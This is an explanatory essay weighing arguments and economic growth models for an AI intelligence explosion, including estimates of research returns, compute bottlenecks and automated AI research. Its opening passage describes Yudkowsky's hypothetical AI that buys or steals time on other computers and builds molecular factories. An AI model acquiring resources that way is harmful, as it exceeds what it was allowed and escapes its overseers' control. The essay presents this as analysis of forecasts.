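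Yudkowsky thought an explosion more likely. He pointed out that an intelligent agent will look for a way round an obstacle, whereas uranium does not resist when someone inserts a rod to slow the reaction. In his scenario the AI first makes all the improvements it can without new chip factories, such as rewriting its software and buying or stealing time on other computers. By then it is clever enough to predict the structures of proteins, and it uses this skill to build molecular factories. In reality AlphaFold, a narrow system that cannot improve itself, learned to predict protein structures very well. This suggests that one impressive skill may not show how far a general process of improvement has gone, though it doesn't refute the argument about returns.

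### Effort divided by difficulty

Written as an equation, Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty is

dI/dt = O ÷ R

- I is the intelligence of the system, and dI/dt is how fast it is rising.
- O is *optimisation power*, the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality.
- R is *recalcitrance*, the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

If the system does all the design work, so that O is proportional to I, and R stays the same, then dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. Faster growth requires R to fall as the system improves. Bostrom imagined a system that people had been improving with constant effort and whose capacity doubled every 18 months. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if R is proportional to 1/I, so each improvement has to make the next one easier. Once the system adds its own effort, growth becomes faster than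 exponential.

For instance, let people's effort stay at c, let the system contribute I, and suppose that the two are equal at the start. Then

dI/dt = a(c + I)I, which gives I(t) = c × x ÷ (2 − x), where x = 2^(t/18)

Here a sets the pace and t is in months. Intelligence doubles after about 7.5 months, has almost quadrupled after 12, and goes to infinity at 18 months, when x reaches 2. With human effort alone, it would only have doubled in those 18 months.

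The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects both assumptions behind the falling recalcitrance. The 18-month doubling comes mostly from computer chips, and a chip with twice as many transistors does not make a computer twice as intelligent. Chips also did not improve under constant effort, since each doubling took more research than the last. If so, the historical record suggests that R rises. This criticism of the example seems right, because the example assumes what most needs evidence.

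Bostrom gave other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, including faster hardware, larger stores of knowledge for an AI to absorb, and the possibility that one clever piece of software is all that is missing. Thorstad accepts that the first two would help but sees no reason to think they would help enough, and he sees no evidence for the third. A contributor to *Superintelligence 6* also found the case for a fast takeoff weak. Extra hardware and stored knowledge can provide only a one-off boost, so the argument has to rest on a huge increase in effort. That is a stronger basis, because a developer whose system can do research can add thousands of researchers as soon as training ends. Whether they would outpace the rising difficulty depends on the returns to research, which have to be measured and can't be worked out from the fraction alone.

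### What human evolution can show

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns could be high comes from human ancestry. *Australopithecus*, *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* appeared roughly two million years apart. If each step in intelligence had needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the second interval would have been far longer than the first. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified", but reached roughly the same conclusion from a longer version.

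The argument also draws on the size of the brain. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection favours larger ones only if they help their owners to survive and reproduce. The steady growth of ancestral human brains suggests that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, perhaps because its wiring had improved. Yudkowsky has stressed that this is evidence about the reproductive benefit of larger brains, and does not directly show how intelligence rises with brain size.

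A more basic limitation of the evidence is that no ancestor designed its descendants' brains. Natural selection shaped them, and it did not become a better designer as brains improved. Evolution can therefore show that large improvements were available not far from a chimpanzee's brain, but not that a better designer would find them fast enough to keep a loop going. In Bostrom's terms, it provides evidence about recalcitrance over one stretch of the past, but not about what happens when the system supplies its own effort.

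It is also unclear how much of humanity's power comes from better brains. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. People today can do far more than people could 10,000 years ago, with much the same brains. The gap between humans and chimpanzees therefore reflects both a biological difference and a long accumulation of tools and knowledge. Still, chimpanzees never began that accumulation, so some difference in the brain must have mattered a great deal. Evolution gives good reason to reject the idea that intelligence is capped at any particular animal's level, but only weak evidence for an intelligence explosion.

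### Whether a machine could design its successor

In his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion, Chollet relied partly on the no-free-lunch theorem. He also argued that improving the brain alone cannot make a mind much more capable, because intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had a small vocabulary, no writing and few difficult problems to work on. In Chollet's view, improving a brain without changing its surroundings would be like speeding up one part of a factory line, which doesn't speed up the factory.

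If the surroundings set the limit, then contrary to the argument's hidden premise, a better designer need not produce a much better design. Chollet added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve most of its great problems. No individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation may eventually do it, using billions of brains and thousands of years of books, tools and mathematics, but he thought the resulting AI would be no more able than a single person to do it again alone.

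Yudkowsky's reply, published by MIRI, uses the Go program AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. Human players learn from other players and from a huge store of past games, and not even the most gifted person could reinvent that knowledge alone. AlphaGo Zero started without any of it and surpassed every human after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky argues that even if a machine needs some experience, it doesn't follow that it needs decades of it.

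He also thought that human geniuses are poor evidence about the limits of minds, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten separate genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. So complex new abilities don't appear in just one person. An AI could be 100 times the size of a human brain or run 10,000 times as fast, whereas Albert Einstein's brain differed far less from other people's. And if surroundings set such a strict limit, it is hard to explain how humans became so much more capable than chimpanzees.

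AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no single system can surpass what a civilisation has learned. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a Go program can play millions of perfectly simulated games, each with a definite winner, while a researcher has to run real experiments on scarce chips and decide what the results mean. Chollet's point about surroundings is therefore a reason to expect delays, but it doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

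His point about civilisation exposes a gap in Good's argument, though. Good compared his machine with any one person, but large teams build AI systems, drawing on the knowledge of many other people. A machine slightly better than the best engineer could not replace a company. The usual answer is that the company can run thousands of copies of the machine, each starting with most of civilisation's written knowledge.

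Chalmers considered two other reasons the process might be impossible. The first is that humans might be close to the highest possible intelligence, or just short of the intelligence needed to design anything smarter than themselves. He saw no reason for evolution to have stopped at exactly such a point. The second is that designers might get stuck at a system that no small change improves, as a climber who only walks uphill can get stuck on a minor peak. But an AI can vary in an enormous number of ways, and designers can also jump to a quite different design.

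### Whether progress would be fast enough

Thorstad does not dispute that machines might reach human intelligence, and he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea. He denies that growth would be fast and last long enough to make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

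His first objection is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion. He also expects good ideas to become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with AI would not help with this, because the remaining problems would be harder for AI too. He also expects single bottlenecks to hold up the whole process, and resource shortages and the laws of physics to slow it down.

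Chalmers had answered some of this in advance. He thought a fairly small difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from early computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. The last point is dated now that OpenAI describes one of its systems as a research intern, but the others are convincing. The proportionality thesis is about a whole series of systems, and the Turing example covers at most one step in it.

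Thorstad's last objection is that huge increases in computing have brought only modest increases in performance. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing produced roughly linear gains.

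This objection depends heavily on the units, as Ord's example of chess ratings shows. So does the proportionality thesis, which has no definite meaning until someone says what a 10 per cent increase in intelligence is. Chalmers admitted that his argument would fail on some scales, and asked only for a measure that fits people's intuitions.

In his essay, Chollet described science as perhaps the closest thing to a self-improving AI that anyone can observe. Science produces better instruments, computers and methods, which help scientists do more science. Yet he thought physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that medicine had improved at a steady rate for decades. He wrote that military empires, investors and robot factories also feed their gains back into growth, but that obstacles always slow them down.

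Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially despite such obstacles, and that some feedback loops run much faster than others. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed human bureaucracies. This helps Chollet's case more than Yudkowsky allowed, because the critics predict that such a process will slow down as it grows. Economic growth isn't a clear counterexample either, because the number of people and machines has been rising throughout.

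But better science has given researchers better tools without giving them better brains, and it has not let anyone copy a trained scientist. An AI that did research could increase both the number and the quality of researchers, so the history of science is only a partial test of whether AI research would speed itself up. Yudkowsky guessed that if researchers could think 1,000 times faster, but had to make do with smaller experiments, AI would progress about 50 times as fast. At that pace, a year's progress would take about a week. The guess isn't based on data, but it illustrates how an intelligence explosion could happen even if experiments slowed research a great deal.

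Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people already know. His case is therefore strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude, and much weaker against an explosion in the looser sense, where several years of ordinary progress happen within months and then stop. Chalmers noted that a limited rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would have many of the same effects.

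### One machine or many

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI could transform the world quickly, but doubts that one machine would leave everyone else behind. He debated this with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and their exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden takeoff by a single AI.

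Yudkowsky summarised the opposing view, intelligence combustion, and attributed it roughly to Hanson, without Hanson's confirmation. On this view, progress in AI comes from the whole world's research, trade and investment. One AI is tiny beside an economy of billions of people, so it gains much less from its work on itself than from everyone else's work. As AI gets cheaper, it does more of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up everywhere. Change could still be fast. Hanson has forecast that the world economy could come to double every year or even every month, and monthly doubling would make it grow 4,096-fold in a year.

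Much of the disagreement is about whether progress comes in large steps. One decisive insight could put a single project far ahead, while thousands of small improvements tend to spread between projects. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view of intelligence. He would be particularly influenced by evidence that the architecture of human brains differs in important ways from that of other primates' brains.

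In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argues that we can't rely on the rest of the world to match a smarter machine just because it is larger. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves through an online forum with help from four chess masters. Human brains combine inefficiently because people can share their thoughts only through slow speech and writing, so one very good mind may match a great many others. However, an economy has far more ways to divide up work than a crowd that has to agree on one chess move.

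A compounding lead also doesn't guarantee dominance. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that self-improvement would have to meet other conditions, besides being rapid, to produce a single dominant agent. If a project could advance faster by buying chips, hiring people or copying its rivals, working alone would put it at a disadvantage.

So far the evidence favours Hanson on this point. Several companies have models of similar ability, and they depend on chips, data and money from a worldwide economy. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes rival efforts to build self-improving AI, including those at OpenAI and the start-ups Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop. That could change if one company automated its research first and kept its methods secret.

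Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and reject the view of intelligence as a single mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts was part of an economic system that he didn't understand and that could do things he could not. On this reading, human history is no evidence that a lone machine could make itself smarter.

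They find the same pattern inside current AI. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others examined two models that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' written reasoning resembled a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections, and strengthening this conversational style made the models more accurate. The style becomes more common even when developers reward a model only for correct answers and don't train it to debate. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to involve billions of people and perhaps trillions of AI agents, which copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. They compare its growth to that of a city.

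The experiments support the claim that debate helps reasoning, but they don't show that the debaters must be separate minds, because in these models one set of parameters produces every voice. Yudkowsky had already written that it makes little practical difference whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, if it pursues its goals coherently. It does matter if the agents have different owners and aims, because they could then check one another. Evans and colleagues want institutions in which AI systems with distinct values check one another in this way.

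Their objection does not weaken Good's hidden premise. A society of agents could get better at designing agents, just as a single machine could, and it might do so faster if debate and the division of labour help. Its dependence on human institutions would slow it down. A company that ran a million copies of one model on its own chips, where they argued, divided and merged again, would depend on those institutions much less and would fit Good's argument as well as any single machine.

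## Whether research gains can outrun diminishing returns

Good assumed that each machine could improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. In many fields that economists have studied, improvements have instead become harder to achieve. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues collected the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). As Chan and colleagues summarise it, keeping a constant rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required substantially more research labour over time, because researchers make the easier discoveries first.

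AI research could escape this pattern because a better AI system, unlike a better variety of wheat, can help develop the next one. Whether progress then speeds up depends on whether the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty.

### The growth model

Most calculations use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

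- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising.
- E is research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are.
- λ measures the gain from more labour. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect".
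- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect".

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β. If the research staff stays the same size, this rate falls by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles. With β = 1, for example, a team that took one year to double A would take two years for the next doubling and four for the one after.

The growth rate stays steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of A requires 2^(β/λ) times as much labour. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β.

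| r | Labour needed to keep the same pace after A doubles |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times as much |
| 1 | 2 times as much |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times as much |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much |

### When AI systems supply the labour

For fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips, Chan and colleagues put E in proportion to A, so that E = kA for some constant k. The equation becomes

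dA/dt = (kA)^λ × A^(1−β) = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β, and the proportional growth rate scales with A^(λ−β). This rate increases with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. The table above leads to the same condition. Each doubling of A doubles the supply of AI labour, which is more than enough to maintain the growth rate only if r is above 1.

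E is exactly proportional to A if A measures how efficiently a company can run its systems, because doubling that efficiency doubles the number of copies it can run. Most estimates, however, measure how little compute a developer needs to train a system to a given level. Better training methods make each copy a more capable researcher without increasing the number of copies, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain in ability has the same effect as a proportional increase in numbers. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

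Cunningham and colleagues report that earlier studies of AI and other software, like those of traditional industries, found that progress would not keep accelerating with a fixed human staff. Full automation could change that result because the AI workforce would grow.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.4. Both values are averages of the central estimates for three areas of AI in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

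For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to halve the compute needed for training. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then A has risen 512-fold, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. The table compares this with a case where λ = 0.8 and β = 1. In that case r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last.

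| Doubling | r = 1.4: length in months | r = 1.4: total months | r = 0.8: length in months | r = 0.8: total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

If r is 0.8, nine doublings take more than six years, and by the end A is growing at less than a third of its original rate.

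The 17-month figure is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but reaching a tenfold pace would take 17 doublings and about 32 months. The estimate of λ, at least, is probably too high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the stepping-on-toes effect should keep λ at or below 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate each exponent separately, but hope the ratio is still usable.

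In the example, A would become infinite after about 19 months, so the equation must fail soon after the tenfold pace arrives, if not before.

### The jump at the start

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, and a company that had just automated its research might start much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. If that counts as a researcher's working day, the chips could support 20 million AI researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands of human ones. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, and they assume that systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than current ones.

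A jump of this kind could compress years of progress even if r were below 1. If λ is 0.8, β is 1 and automation makes the effective workforce ten times larger overnight, progress is at first 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as fast. It slows down with each doubling, but the first nine doublings take about a year, compared with more than three years at a steady 4.5 months each.

The same equation gives absurd answers for very large jumps. With λ = 1.40, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would make progress about 400,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing level of A limits the benefit of extra labour, but Ho and Whitfill note that its parameters are harder to estimate.

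### Estimating r from papers and payrolls

Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6. If research effort quadruples instead, r is about 0.8.

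They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers in each area as a proxy for research labour. (Chan and colleagues describe the proxy as the number of different authors.) The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models had the highest, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1, at which progress would fade.

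These intervals are wide partly because each area has only one average figure for software progress, instead of a series of measurements over time. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was constant and combine that figure with fairly neutral starting assumptions about λ and β. Computer chess has much better data, because programs have had ratings for decades, but it is probably less relevant to an intelligence explosion.

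Their second method avoids counting papers. It uses figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, over which they estimate that staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled. They give compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. Expressed as continuous growth rates, the figures give

r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

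The same researchers, studying roughly the same technology, get a central value for r of 1.9 from paper counts and slightly less than 1 from one company's payroll and computing bills. The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is strong evidence that r is above 1 only if paper counts are a fair measure of research effort, which is one of the weakest assumptions in the method.

Research also uses chips for experiments, not just labour. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour can only partly make up for a fixed supply of chips, the effective value of r could be a third of what they estimated, which would put it below 1 in every case. It is unclear how far labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting answers from two versions of their model.

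### Errors in both directions

Counting research effort is difficult because ideas move between fields. Many language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers and draw heavily on work in computer vision. A count of papers about language misses that work, and a count of OpenAI's staff misses what OpenAI learned from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the leading companies. If so, total research effort grew more slowly than the company figures suggest, and the true r is higher than 0.96. But counting all of computer vision would include much work that is irrelevant to language models, which could make the estimate of r too high or too low.

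The measure of software progress matters even more. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. They thought the usual figure of a threefold gain each year was too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho agrees. His best guess is a tenfold gain each year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how this range would change the estimate based on OpenAI's staff and spending, if everything else stayed the same.

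| Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 |

Changing a single input within its range of uncertainty can therefore move r from a value that implies a clear fizzle to one that implies a very strong explosion. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak, because published estimates of progress in pretraining range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year once their margins of error are included. Whitfill has argued that one of Ho's earlier papers might have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

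Some of the measured progress may also come from more chips rather than better ideas. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM when trained with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient when trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer that kept training larger transformers each year would therefore have seen efficiency rise without inventing anything. These gains would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing, so the value of r that matters for a software intelligence explosion would be lower than the historical value.

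This is a serious objection, though the experiments behind it were small. The largest used about 10¹⁸ operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 10²³, 100,000 times as many. Ho also notes that AI systems improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress comes mainly from scale.

r also equates better researchers with more researchers. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose text was often incoherent, would probably have little effect on the world. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, gains in ability would add more to research than r accounts for, and r would be too low. However, intelligence may have risen much more slowly than efficiency, in which case an r that measured progress in intelligence would be lower.

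On balance, the evidence makes it plausible that r is above 1, and perhaps somewhat more likely than not if chips for experiments are not a serious constraint. It does not support any particular value of r, or much confidence in forecasts that depend on one, such as the forecast of 17 months.

### How long the returns would have to last

Even a high r has to fall eventually, and some limits are close. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If these programs already use half the chip's capacity, research can at most double their efficiency. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

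An explosion in the looser sense can happen even if r stays high only for a while. If the numbers in Chan and colleagues' example held for only four doublings, or about a year, and r then dropped to exactly 1, progress would stop accelerating but continue at about three times its original pace. If r dropped below 1 instead, the pace would gradually decline from that level.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden model research done by a mixture of human and AI labour, with the AI share growing as the systems become more efficient. They put the chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60 per cent, and the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20 per cent. These are informed guesses that depend on the uncertain value of r, but they place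 much of the probability between a fizzle and a singularity.

### A test for partly automated research

Everything so far concerns a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do part of the work. They multiply three elasticities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

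AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the product is above 1.

The return to research is the same ratio as r, but it counts compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, as well as human labour, as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, they find that each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, since either one doubles effective compute. They define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score, so the elasticity of capability with respect to effective compute is 6.5.

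The remaining term is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort, and they have almost no direct evidence for it. So they work out how large it would have to be:

1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1

The response therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

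The threshold is easier to understand over a whole doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which raises models by about 4.5 points. If each point adds roughly 15 per cent to research effort, that doubles the effort, which is exactly enough to keep the same pace when the return to research is 1. The condition for full automation is a special case. When AI labour is the only input and rises in proportion to A, the second and third elasticities multiply to 1, so the condition becomes r > 1.

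### From a fourfold gain to 9 per cent

To see whether AI has been near the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at a time when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic staff answering a survey estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point multiplied productivity by

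4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

Productivity rose by 9 per cent per point, short of the 15 per cent threshold. It would have had to rise more than ninefold over the 16 points to reach that threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also applies only to people's work, which is just part of research. If labour is a third of research effort and chips are the rest, making labour four times as productive multiplies total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is about 3 per cent per point.

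The other uncertain number, the yearly gain in efficiency, has the opposite effect. Replacing the threefold gain with Ho's tenfold one would raise the return to research to about 2.1. The table shows the product of the three elasticities in each case.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 9% more research effort per point | 3% more research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.39 |

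Only the most favourable combination passes the test, and it requires taking the staff's own estimate at face value and ignoring the part of research that depends on chips. So the conclusion that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration over this period looks fairly sound, even though the individual numbers are poor.

That conclusion is about an average, though, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each extra point to have a larger effect than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither of the earliest models was useful in a laboratory. The effect per point may also have grown within the 16 points. If the first eight raised productivity by 10 per cent in total and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent increase would be more than 17 per cent a point, above the threshold. The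 survey cannot rule this out because it gives only the total.

Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably nearing the threshold. A company could test this more directly with a randomised trial, which Cunningham and colleagues would like to see. It could give some research teams its newest model and others a model that scores a few points lower, then compare how much each group improved the next system. Lines of code would be a poor measure, because a team can write several times as much code without finding better methods any faster.

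## What could slow the loop: computing power, data, human tasks and time

Progress could stall even if the returns to research effort are above 1, because automated research also needs chips for experiments and training, data to learn from, people to do whatever AI can't, and time. Chan and colleagues treat these limits separately from diminishing returns, and the evidence on most of them is thin.

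### Chips for experiments

If a company's research staff grew a hundredfold overnight but its stock of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a hundredth as many chips as before for testing ideas. Good researchers can partly make up for this by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones and dropping bad ideas early, but they eventually have to run tests to find out whether a method works.

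The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, but if σ is below 1, the stock of chips limits how far research effort can rise. The table shows how much research effort rises with a fixed stock of chips if labour and compute start with equal weight.

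| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the simpler version of their model, this response implies a σ of 2.58, so a fixed supply of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

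Their second version counts experiments instead of chips. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so this version assumes that experiments have to grow with the company's largest models. If research compute rises tenfold while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, the company can run only a tenth as many full-scale experiments. By this count, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help, because the company uses them to train a better model on the same chips, so a full-scale experiment takes as many chips as before.

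If σ is below 1, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So the possibility of such an explosion depends almost entirely on whether experiments must grow in scale with the largest models.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments. An error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio stayed constant. But a constant ratio also means a constant number of full-scale experiments, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason.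 The first estimate drops to 0.89, just on the other side of the line, when they calculate the price of compute differently.

The most promising way around the limit is to learn more from small experiments. Developers already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were reliable, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests as they could at full scale. A single gain of that kind would raise the limit but not remove it, so the loop could keep accelerating only if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. Still, a much higher limit might allow several years of progress in a few months.

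Companies can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. That is fast, but slow compared with a workforce that could grow a thousandfold when a company automates its research.

### Methods that need large training runs

The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM in larger training runs was one result of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tried to find out how much of the past gain in efficiency came from methods that help mainly at large scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and had found that changes in how well models scale contributed negligibly to that gain.

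Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements had each less than doubled efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but together the improvements raised efficiency only 7.9-fold.

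At the training budgets of 2023, however, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352. DeepMind's better rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, introduced with Chinchilla, accounts for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The first two factors depend on scale. In a run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be about 20-fold, less than hardware would improve over ten years under Moore's law.

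This makes historical rates of progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. If developers train these models with more compute each year, their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

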